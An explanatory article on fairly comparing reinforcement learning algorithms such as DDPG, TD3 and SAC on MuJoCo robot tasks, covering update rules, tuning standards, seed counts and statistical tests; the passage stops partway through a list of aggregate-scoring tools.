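# Fair comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms on MuJoCo benchmarks

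## Which algorithms and tasks are being compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Much of the research on controlling robots this way takes place in simulation, usually with a small set of robots in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Researchers train several algorithms on the same robots, measure how well each one learns to walk or run, and rank the algorithms by score. The scores also depend on choices outside the algorithm, such as how often its networks update, how long researchers tuned its settings, and how many training runs they averaged.

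### States, actions and rewards

At each moment the simulator supplies a state, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. The program responds with an action, a list of numbers that sets the torque at each motor. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and produces a reward and the next state. This exchange is an environment step, and the state, action, reward, and next state together form a transition. An episode ends after a fixed number of steps or, on some tasks, when the robot falls. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and papers report it as the score on MuJoCo tasks.

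A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A deterministic policy outputs one action per state, so the algorithm has to add random noise while gathering data to try other actions. A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. In the algorithms below, the policy is a neural network, also called the actor.

A separate network, the critic, estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. It can learn from single transitions because of the Bellman equation, under which an action's value should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action. The discount factor is usually 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the sum of the observed reward and the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state.

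A replay buffer and target networks make this workable. The buffer stores past transitions, typically up to a million, and the algorithm draws random batches from it, so each transition can be used many times. Target networks are needed because a critic that learns from its own estimates changes its targets as it learns. The algorithm therefore computes the targets from a second copy of the network that changes slowly, commonly moving 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update.

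### The five robots

Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, offers eleven MuJoCo environments, and most comparisons include the same five. In *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) grade these five by size as simple (Hopper), medium (HalfCheetah and Walker2d) or hard (Ant and Humanoid).

| Task | Robot | Numbers in an observation | Numbers in an action |
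|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | flat (2D) figure with one leg | 11 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | flat runner with nine body parts | 17 | 6 |
| Walker2d | flat figure with two legs | 17 | 6 |
| Ant | 3D robot with four legs | 105 | 8 |
| Humanoid | 3D robot with legs and arms | 348 | 17 |

These sizes apply to version 5 of the tasks. Gymnasium's *Ant* page for version 4 lists only 27 observations because that version left out the contact forces by default.

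All five robots earn reward mainly for moving forward, but the other reward terms affect how their scores should be read. According to Gymnasium's *Ant* page for version 5, the robot receives 1 point for every step on which its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, so an ant that stands still throughout collects close to 1,000 points. A return of 4,000 over a full episode implies an average speed of at least 3 metres per second. On Humanoid, the bonus for staying upright is 5 points a step, according to Gymnasium's *Humanoid* page, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points. Raw returns on different tasks are therefore not directly comparable and need rescaling before they are averaged.

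### How DDPG, TD3 and SAC update their networks

The recurring comparison in this literature is between deterministic and stochastic policies. The deterministic methods are DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and its successor TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced. The standard stochastic method is SAC (soft actor-critic), in the version described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018).

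All three train each critic $Q_\theta$ by the same rule, which is to reduce the squared gap $(Q_\theta(s,a) - y)^2$ on transitions from the replay buffer. They differ in the target $y$. Write $\mu_\phi(s)$ for the action of a deterministic policy, $\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$ for the probability density that a stochastic policy gives to an action, $\gamma$ for the discount factor, $s'$ and $a'$ for the next state and action, and a bar for the slow copy of a network. Then:

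$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DDPG:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a'), && a' = \mu_{\bar\phi}(s') \\
\text{TD3:}\quad & y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s', a'), && a' = \mu_{\bar\phi}(s') + \epsilon \\
\text{SAC:}\quad & y = r + \gamma \Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a' \mid s')\Big], && a' \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s')
\end{aligned}
$$

The actor then changes so as to raise the following quantity, averaged over states from the buffer:

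$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DDPG:}\quad & Q_\theta(s, \mu_\phi(s)) \\
\text{TD3:}\quad & Q_{\theta_1}(s, \mu_\phi(s)) \quad \text{(on every second critic update)} \\
\text{SAC:}\quad & \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s, a) - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s), \quad a \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s)
\end{aligned}
$$

DDPG is the simplest version. Its critic is a smooth function of the action, so the algorithm can compute which small change in torque would raise the estimated return, then adjust the actor's weights to move the action in that direction.

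This scheme's weakness is that the actor favors actions the critic overrates. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by 1 in either direction with equal odds. The higher of the two estimates then averages 10.5, although the errors average zero. This overestimate enters the next target and spreads to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a version of this bias arises with deterministic actors under mild conditions. They also measured it on Hopper and Walker2d, where DDPG's value estimates were clearly higher than the returns its policy achieved.

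TD3 adds three things to DDPG. It trains two critics and builds the target from the lower of their two estimates, which reduces overestimation but introduces some underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors tend not to spread. TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's estimates can improve before the policy changes. Finally, it adds a little noise $\epsilon$ to the action inside the target (standard deviation 0.2, clipped to ±0.5) to keep the critic from learning a narrow peak of high value around one exact action. This noise is separate from the exploration noise (standard deviation 0.1) that TD3 adds to its actions in the simulator.

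SAC also takes the lower of two critics, an idea SAC's inventors credit to the TD3 paper. Its own contribution is the term $-\alpha \log \pi_\phi$. The value of $-\log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)$ is large when the sampled action was unlikely, and its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The term therefore adds a bonus for randomness, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of that bonus relative to reward. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. Because SAC samples $a'$ from a distribution, it needs no separate target noise. It also keeps no slow copy of the actor.

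A good temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies by task and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the algorithm learn $\alpha$ by lowering

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s) - \alpha \bar{\mathcal{H}}\big],$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the target entropy, the level of randomness that SAC is meant to maintain. The slope of this expression in $\alpha$ is the policy's current entropy minus the target. When the policy is more random than the target, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus shrinks; when it is less random, $\alpha$ rises. The default target is minus the number of action dimensions, so −6 for HalfCheetah. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, and −1 per dimension is the entropy of a uniform spread over an interval about 0.37 wide, where the full range of a motor command runs from −1 to 1.

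The three algorithms are more closely related than their names suggest, and *OffCon³* (Ball and Roberts, 2021) places deterministic methods and SAC in a single family. The names also don't fully specify the algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves SAC's number of critics and number of updates per environment step unspecified, and its actor follows the average of the critics, whereas Haarnoja and colleagues use the minimum.

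Most results tables also include PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), both of which use stochastic policies. They are on-policy, meaning they learn from data the current policy has just gathered, then discard it and collect fresh samples for nearly every update.

### Runs, seeds and learning curves

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training starts, such as the size of each weight adjustment (the learning rate) or the number of transitions in a batch. Haarnoja and colleagues list twelve for SAC. A configuration is one choice of values for all of them. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which determines the initial network weights, the robot's starting position and the exploration noise. A run is one complete training with one seed. Two runs of the same configuration with different seeds can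 end with quite different scores.

Researchers plot runs as learning curves of return against environment steps. Spinning Up, a teaching resource from OpenAI, describes a common procedure for methods that use a replay buffer. Every 10,000 steps, the program runs ten test episodes without exploration noise (using the mean action for SAC) and records the average return. The solid line shows the mean over ten seeds, and the shaded band shows the standard deviation. Fujimoto and colleagues instead shade half a standard deviation, and Haarnoja and colleagues shade the range from the worst to the best of five runs.

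The height of the curve near its left edge is the early score, which shows how much an algorithm learns from little data, and the height at the right edge is the final score. Curves can cross, so it matters where they are read. Wu and colleagues compared their method with a variant of SAC and found a statistically significant gap on three of the five tasks at 100,000 steps; at 300,000 steps a gap remained on one. Some papers instead report the curve's highest point. For TD3 on Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues report a maximum average return of 3,564 and an average of 3,305 over the last ten evaluations.

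### A typical results table

The figures below are rounded from the main results table in the TD3 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues. Each is the maximum average return over ten runs of a million environment steps, and ± marks one standard deviation.

| Task | TD3 | DDPG | Our DDPG | PPO | TRPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 ± 859 | 3,306 | 8,577 | 1,795 | −16 | 2,347 |
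| Hopper | 3,564 ± 115 | 2,020 | 1,860 | 2,165 | 2,471 | 2,997 |
| Walker2d | 4,683 ± 540 | 1,844 | 3,098 | 3,318 | 2,321 | 1,284 |
| Ant | 4,372 ± 1,000 | 1,005 | 889 | 1,083 | −76 | 655 |

A reader who has only these numbers lacks several facts, most of which Fujimoto and colleagues supply elsewhere in the paper:

- The number of updates. SAC made one update per environment step here, against four in the results that its inventors had published.
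- The number of critics. TD3 has two and DDPG one, and the SAC column belongs to an earlier version that did not yet take the lower of two critics in its target.
- The tuning. "DDPG" and "Our DDPG" follow the same update rule with different settings; the actor's learning rate, for instance, is ten times higher in the second. The SAC runs multiply rewards by 3 on Walker2d and Ant but not on the other two tasks. How many configurations anyone tried for each column is not in the table.
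- The spread between seeds, which appears for TD3 and for no other column.
- The code. TD3 and "Our DDPG" ran on the paper's own implementation, SAC on its inventors' code, and the remaining columns on OpenAI's Baselines library.
- The simulator version. These are version 1 tasks, and the current ones are version 5.

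## What should a fair comparison hold equal?

The TD3 results table uses two standards of fairness. "Our DDPG" shares TD3's settings, so the gap between the two comes from TD3's three additions. The gap between TD3 and PPO or TRPO also includes every difference between two codebases. Researchers use other standards too, and the choice of standard can decide which method ranks first.

### Five meanings of fairness

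| Standard | What the researcher holds equal | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | every hyperparameter that the methods share | how much one component changes the return |
| Equal tuning | the tuning budget of each method | which method can score higher after someone tunes it |
| Shared configuration | one configuration per method on all tasks | which method works on many tasks without retuning |
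| Equal cost | computation, or hours on the same machine | which method earns more return from a fixed budget |
| As released | the tasks and the scoring only | which existing package to download |

Ball and Roberts hold the settings identical. They report that SAC and TD3 can be statistically indistinguishable with matched hyperparameters, and they released one code base with both methods to remove implementation differences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) followed the same rule in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* when they tested variants of REDQ, their method built on SAC. They kept one code base and changed only how it computes the critic's target. Any change in return then comes from that difference or from chance. The other four standards compare whole packages, so a win under any of them does not show what caused it.

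A fair comparison tunes each method equally, so that each runs at its own best settings. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) say that, at a minimum, every method should get the same number of configurations. For example, if a method with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, a method with two is tested at every combination of three values of one and two of the other. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) used search ranges that gave each method a similar number of tuning runs on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. It picked each method's best configuration using four seeds on each of two tasks, then ran that configuration on 12 new seeds. The new seeds matter because the configuration with the best of many noisy averages has usually benefited from luck.

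Critics of equal tuning object that it hides how much tuning a method needs. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the extreme case of an algorithm that counts every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter, so that tuning alone would find the optimal policy and the algorithm would look perfect. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, found some evidence of a milder version in several normalization variants of PPO, concluding that some apparent improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning.

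Jordan and colleagues want to know which algorithms do well on many tasks with little or no tuning for each. One way to find out is to run an algorithm with the same hyperparameter configuration on every task. For each algorithm, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages each configuration's score over all tasks, then reruns the best configuration many more times. In the paper's demonstration, the algorithms ranked the same as under per-environment tuning, but one neural-network agent that had looked reliable failed badly on two of the tasks.

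A fair comparison could hold parameter count, computation or training time equal. Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with MBPO, which learns a model of the simulator and trains partly on data the model generates. REDQ used between 26% and 70% as many parameters as MBPO, and MBPO took roughly 75% longer on the same graphics card. Equal computation can also take unequal time, because extra updates have to run one after another, whereas a larger network mostly adds work that a graphics card can do in parallel (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*).

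The as-released standard suits a practitioner choosing between two code bases, and Patterson and colleagues accept it for that purpose. They warn, however, that a code base's developers probably set its defaults on a few simulated tasks. Rainbow, a method for Atari video games, shows the danger. SimPLe's inventors reported that their newer method beat Rainbow when both learned from only 100,000 actions. Another group then retuned Rainbow for that short training length, and it beat SimPLe. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that the Rainbow algorithm itself did not change.

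### One task, two methods, three learning rates

An invented example shows how far the standards can pull apart. Methods A and B each train for a million environment steps on one task, at three learning rates, and reach these average returns:

| Learning rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 3,000 | 5,200 |
| 3e-4 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 1e-3 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Average | 3,333 | 4,233 |

The result of comparing methods A and B can depend on how researchers choose the learning rate. For example, A might win by 1,000 points when both use 3e-4, while B wins by 200 when each uses its best rate and by 900 when scores are averaged over the grid of rates.

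The grid average corresponds to a proposal by Jordan and colleagues, who attach to each algorithm a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, draw a fresh configuration for every run, and score the results. They reason that someone facing a new problem does not know the right values in advance, so the score should include runs with bad configurations.

The table doesn't have enough information to apply the other standards. Under a shared configuration, the result on this task depends on the rest of the benchmark. If 3e-4 gave B its best average over five robots, B would have to use 3e-4 here too, and would lose. Under the as-released standard, B wins if its released learning rate is 1e-4 and loses if it is 3e-4, provided that A's released rate is A's best.

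B's lead of 200 is also uncertain. B did best at the lowest rate in the grid, and Patterson and colleagues advise widening the range in such a case. An untried lower rate might do better still, so the true lead could be larger. The lead could also be due entirely to chance, since the standard deviation between TD3's runs on Ant was 1,000.

If B needs four times as much computation per environment step as A, the returns in the table don't change, because the table counts environment steps. But in the time A takes to finish a million steps, B finishes only 250,000, and its return at that point is probably well below 5,200. Tuning B also takes more computation. One full run of B uses as much as four runs of A, so an experimenter with only that much computation can try all three learning rates for A and get 5,000, but has to guess one for B, which gives 4,233 on average.

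How much this should count against B depends on the price of data. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, put both costs into one budget,

$$F = C + \delta D,$$

where $C$ is computation, $D$ is the number of environment steps, and $\delta$ is the price of one step in units of computation. Say that A uses 1 unit of computation per step and B uses 4. If steps are free, B costs four times as much as A. If a step costs 100 units, as it might on a physical robot, the totals per step are 104 and 101, and B costs about 3% more.

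### Why identical settings can be unfair

A shared hyperparameter value is neutral only if it suits both methods about equally. In the example, 3e-4 is the best learning rate for A and the second best for B. If A's inventors found that default, then B is running with a value tuned for A.

Rybkin and colleagues measured this effect by comparing SAC at different UTDs on OpenAI Gym tasks. They tuned the learning rate and batch size at a UTD of 2 and used those values at every other UTD, as many papers do. Then they tried lowering both values as the UTD rose. The adjusted values gave better results at UTDs other than 2, and the gain grew with the UTD. They argue that frequent updates make the critic overfit the stored data and gradually lose its ability to learn new targets. Smaller batches counter the overfitting, and lower learning rates slow the loss of that ability.

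How much of a problem matched hyperparameters cause depends on how closely the methods are related. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained two agents on 26 Atari games, in about 108,000 runs, while varying 12 hyperparameters. The best values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not to longer training, and not between games. Both agents derive from the same Q-learning algorithm, and SAC and TD3 similarly share most of their components. Matched settings are therefore probably easier to justify for SAC against TD3 than for SAC against PPO, although Atari results are weak evidence for MuJoCo.

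Some settings exist in only one of the methods. SAC has a target entropy, while TD3 has exploration noise, target noise and a delay between actor updates. No value of TD3's noise is equivalent to a value of SAC's target entropy, so a researcher has to leave each setting at its default or tune it. Even a careful matched comparison of SAC and TD3 is therefore partly an as-released comparison, and the unmatched settings include those that control exploration, where deterministic and stochastic policies differ most.

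Patterson and colleagues add a human source of unfairness they call the designer's curse, in which designers spend months with their own method and far less time with its rivals. In one of their examples, a new agent looked much better than DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, on a simulated moon landing. The DQN settings came from another task, and retuning them greatly improved DQN's score. They recommend extra work on the baselines, even at the risk of giving them a small advantage. Where a full set of experiments takes too many resources, designers can handicap their own method, for instance by giving it a smaller network. If it still wins, its true advantage is at least as large as the margin.

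### Do UTD and ensemble size belong to the algorithm?

REDQ makes 20 updates per environment step (G = 20) and trains ten critics (N = 10). It builds each target from the lower estimate of two randomly chosen critics (M = 2). Chen and colleagues describe the high update-to-data (UTD) ratio and the ensemble as "ingredients" of the method, which makes them part of the algorithm. They also call G, N and M hyperparameters, and note that at G = 1 and N = M = 2 REDQ reduces to the underlying method, such as SAC. (The match is not quite exact, since REDQ's actor is trained on the average of the critics, not the minimum.) On this second description, REDQ is SAC with more computation, making 20 × 10 = 200 critic updates per environment step instead of 2.

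Fu and colleagues treat network size and the update-to-data (UTD) ratio as the two main uses of computation, and the researcher must decide how to divide a compute budget between them. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise considers the computation an ensemble requires. It credits REDQ's ten critics with reducing bias, but objects that they make the algorithm computationally intensive and sets out to use fewer.

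The two views call for different baselines. If a high UTD ratio is part of REDQ, REDQ should be compared with SAC as people normally run it, with one update per step. If UTD is a resource to hold equal, SAC should get 20 updates per step too. Chen and colleagues ran both comparisons. SAC with 20 updates did poorly on Ant and Humanoid, where its value estimates were erratic, so REDQ's advantage doesn't come only from making more updates. The comparison may still have been unfair to SAC. Chen and colleagues describe that baseline as SAC with the number of updates per step raised to 20, and the results of Rybkin and colleagues suggest that a smaller batch and a lower learning rate would have helped it.

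A reasonable rule is to treat a setting as a resource if it requires extra computation and other methods could adopt it. G, the number of updates per environment step, and N, the number of critics, both qualify, since Chen and colleagues say that REDQ can run on top of TD3 or DDPG as well as SAC. M, the number of critics sampled for each target, is part of the algorithm, because it changes how the target is computed with almost no extra computation. The rule matters when comparing deterministic and stochastic policies, because going from ordinary TD3 to SAC-based REDQ changes the type of policy and also multiplies the number of critic updates by 100.

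### What are benchmark scores for?

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, questions the assumption that a higher score means a better method. Castro argues that academic benchmarks "exist to advance science" and that the field should work harder at understanding agents instead of focusing only on how well they perform. The paper's examples come from Atari, where the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of games. Castro recommends tuning on one set of tasks and comparing on another, and studying each task individually instead of relying on an average.

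Identical settings are best when the aim is to explain a difference in performance. The advice to tune and compare on separate sets of tasks is harder to follow on MuJoCo, because keeping two of the five standard robots for tuning leaves three for the comparison. It is also unclear what those robots represent. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a study of the Hopper task, concludes that researchers still need to work out what their benchmarks represent.

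*Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, separates two uses of a simulator. Some researchers want to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the best possible Go player. Others use it as a stand-in for learning in the real world, where there is one environment and every mistake has consequences. Researchers solving a simulator may run many copies at once, reset it to any state, and keep the best policy found. Those using it as a stand-in should do none of this, and should count the reward earned during learning.

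A fair experiment looks different when the simulator is a proxy for a real system. Vandergrift and colleagues found that PQN, a method that learns from many copies of a simulator in parallel, learned a small Atari-like game much more slowly with one copy than with 128. They also object to ordinary tuning in proxy experiments, because the researcher restarts the simulator for each configuration and discards the bad runs, while the operator of a real plant would bear the consequences of all of them.

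One reply is that an experiment's purpose is usually clear from its context. Vandergrift and colleagues offer a counterexample in Dreamer, an agent that plays Minecraft. Dreamer learns its own model of the game, which would be pointless if the goal were only to solve an available simulator, yet it trains on 64 copies of the game.

MuJoCo comparisons are just as mixed. The TD3 table's limit of a million environment steps makes sense if data is expensive, while its use of maximum returns makes sense if the researcher can save the best policy. If the goal is to solve the simulator, equal tuning under an equal computing budget is a sensible standard. If the simulator is a proxy, a shared configuration or the released defaults are closer to fair, and steps spent on tuning should count as data. Counted this way, each method in the invented example used three million environment steps, not one million,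 to find its best learning rate.

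## How many random seeds does a ranking need?

Under all of these standards, researchers compare averages over runs, and an average over a few runs can be far from the average over many. The number of runs a ranking needs depends mainly on the size of the true gap between two methods relative to the spread between runs of the same method. Reliably detecting a gap twice the spread takes about six runs per method, and detecting one half the spread takes about 63.

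### Why runs of one algorithm end far apart

Patterson and colleagues trace the differences between runs to the networks' random initial weights and the data each run happens to see. These two sources compound each other because a reinforcement learning program generates its own training data, and the quality of that data depends on what the program has already learned.

In one run of DDPG on Hopper, early exploration noise may happen to produce a clumsy hop that earns some reward. The critic raises its estimate for such actions, the actor repeats them, and the replay buffer fills with hopping. In another run, the robot might fall over whenever it moves, so the critic learns that standing still is best and the buffer fills with standing. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that DDPG on Hopper tends toward the second outcome, surviving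 until the episode's time limit and earning roughly 1,000 points.

Scores can therefore fall into separate clusters. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that training scores often have one cluster near the starting level and another near the final level. Almost no run may then score near the average. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, DQN agents learning to drive a simulated car up a hill need about 425 steps on average, but most need about 500 and some need only 250.

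Reusing the same seeds does not remove the problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one Atari method 100 times, then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds. The paired scores barely correlated because graphics cards do not always perform their arithmetic in the same order. Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, they would only show how the methods compare on those seeds.

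### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. They repeated the experiment with DDPG in the supplement.

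The original paper covers four algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, another on-policy method) on four MuJoCo tasks, but later accounts sometimes misreport this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the experiment as a test of five algorithms, including TD3 and SAC, on six tasks. TD3 and SAC came out the year after the original paper.

The split is a striking example, but it doesn't give an error rate. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and one division is weak evidence of what a typical one looks like. The p-value also applies to the curves as a whole, not to final scores.

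In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five HalfCheetah runs, even though both sets came from the same DDPG code. To measure how often such false positives occur, they drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often a test declared the groups different. A test at the usual 5% level should do so 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have unequal spreads, did so slightly more often, and a test based on bootstrap intervals did so about 10% of the time.

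With five runs, missing real differences between algorithms is a bigger problem than false alarms at these rates.

### How many runs it takes to detect a gap

Suppose that runs of each method scatter around its true average with standard deviation σ. If a researcher averages $n$ runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of its own, called the standard error, equal to $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to clear that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

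$$
n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{true gap}}{\sigma}.
$$

For a gap of half a standard deviation, $n = 2 \times 7.84 / 0.25$, which rounds up to 63 runs per method. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, checked such figures by simulation. They drew scores from two normal distributions a known distance apart, ran Welch's t-test, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the share of experiments in which the test detected the gap.

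| True gap (in standard deviations) | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 20 runs each | Runs from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 34% | 63 |
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 86% | 16 |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | over 99% | 4 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, because the test must also allow for error in the estimated spread. For a gap of 0.5, the 2019 guide recommends about 100 runs, compared with the formula's 63. The simulation found the gap 69% of the time with 50 runs and 94% of the time with 100, and it tested no sizes in between, so its results are consistent with 63.

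The number of seeds needed depends on the task. TD3's standard deviation on Ant was about 1,000 points. If a rival had the same spread, ten runs of each would reliably detect only gaps of about 1,250 points or more. On Hopper, where TD3's standard deviation was 115, ten runs of each would detect a gap of about 150 points. In the invented example, method B led method A by 200 points. If both had a standard deviation of 1,000, reliably detecting that lead would take 392 runs per method.

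The number of seeds needed also depends on the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran four methods five times each on Hopper. The 95% interval for average return was 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO and 607 to 2,370 for DDPG.

Many results tables put the highest average in bold without a significance test. This practice detects more real differences than a test does, but it also gets the order wrong more often. With a true gap of half a standard deviation and five runs per method, the worse method has the higher average 21% of the time. About 22 runs per method would reduce that to 5%.

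Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With five runs per method, the observed gap usually has to reach about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant under Welch's test. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations, experiments that pass the test will tend to show a gap about three times too large. A group that plans a replication around the published gap will then use far too few runs.

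In the 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah, for two million steps per run, using the Spinning Up code. SAC's average performance was 0.93 standard deviations higher. They estimate that detecting this gap takes between 10 and 15 runs per method. A comparison with five runs each would miss it about three times in four. These results cover only one task and one code base with its own settings, so they don't establish that stochastic policies such as SAC's are better.

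The same arithmetic applies to the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, where *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. At that spread, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of two points takes about 99.

#### Estimating the spread first

The formula requires σ, which nobody knows in advance, so researchers usually estimate it with a pilot study. In their 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network weights. In five pilot runs each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905 respectively, and the gap was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). From the pilot's standard deviations, they calculated that a one-sided test would miss a gap of that size 51% of the time with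 five runs of each version and 19% of the time with ten. They then used ten runs of each, and the gap was significant (p = 0.0037).

A five-run pilot can mislead, though, because it tends to underestimate the spread. In one of their calculations, detecting a gap of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs, but if the pilot underestimates the spread by 40%, which is not unusual with five runs, seven appear to be enough. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation calls for. The researcher should also fix the number of runs before looking at the main results, since adding runs until a test passes produces many false positives.

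#### Which test to use

Both papers by Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test. In the 2019 simulations, it stayed closer to its nominal error rate than the alternatives when scores were skewed or bimodal. Rank-based tests such as Mann–Whitney, often suggested for irregular data, did badly when the two methods' score distributions had different shapes, and did worse with more runs. When the shape is in doubt, the 2019 paper suggests testing at the 1% level.

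### What the shaded band on a plot means

The table shows how wide the common kinds of band would be for a method whose runs have a standard deviation of 1,000 points.

| Band | What it describes | Width with 5 runs | Width with 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | how far a single run tends to fall from the average | ±1,000 | ±1,000 |
| Half a standard deviation | the same, drawn at half size | ±500 | ±500 |
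| Standard error | how uncertain the average is | ±450 | ±220 |
| 95% confidence interval | a range that would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments | ±1,240 | ±470 |

A standard deviation band does not shrink with more runs, so it cannot show whether the researcher used enough of them. A standard error band does shrink, but with five runs it is only a little over a third as wide as the 95% confidence interval, and a reader who mistakes it for that interval may see a difference between algorithms that the data do not support. The TD3 paper plots a band of half a standard deviation over ten runs, which is wider than the standard error and narrower than the 95% interval.

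Two methods can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Two 95% intervals of the same width overlap until the averages are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but a test on the difference needs a gap of only about 2.8 to reach significance at the 5% level. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself. When there are fewer than ten runs, Colas and colleagues advise in their 2019 guide plotting every run's curve along with the average, which also reveals clusters of runs that a band would hide.

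### Comparing methods on several tasks

If two methods are equal, a paper that compares them on five robots, with an independent test at the 5% level for each, has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the five tests uses a 1% level. The stricter level reduces power, so detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes 94 runs per method instead of 63.

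Counting wins is even weaker evidence, because a method exactly as good as its rival will have the higher average on at least four of five tasks 19% of the time.

Chan and colleagues rank the algorithms within each task, average the ranks over tasks, and correct for the number of pairs they compare. They applied this to DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and an older on-policy method on Gym control tasks, measuring both performance and reliability, such as the spread between runs and the average score of the worst runs. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. A practitioner who can train only once may reasonably prefer the algorithm with the second-highest average if its spread is smaller.

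Agarwal and colleagues take another route, and pool the scores from all tasks into one estimate. They first rescale each task's scores. On Atari, 0 stands for random play and 1 for an average human. They then propose four tools:

- **Interquartile mean (IQM).** Put every run on every task into one list, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. A single spectacular game cannot dominate the result, as it can with an ordinary mean. The IQM also uses far more of the data than the median over tasks, which would not change if nearly half the tasks scored zero.
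- **Stratified bootstrap interval.** Draw a new set of runs from the existing ones, with replacement, separately for each task. Recalculate the IQM, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval.
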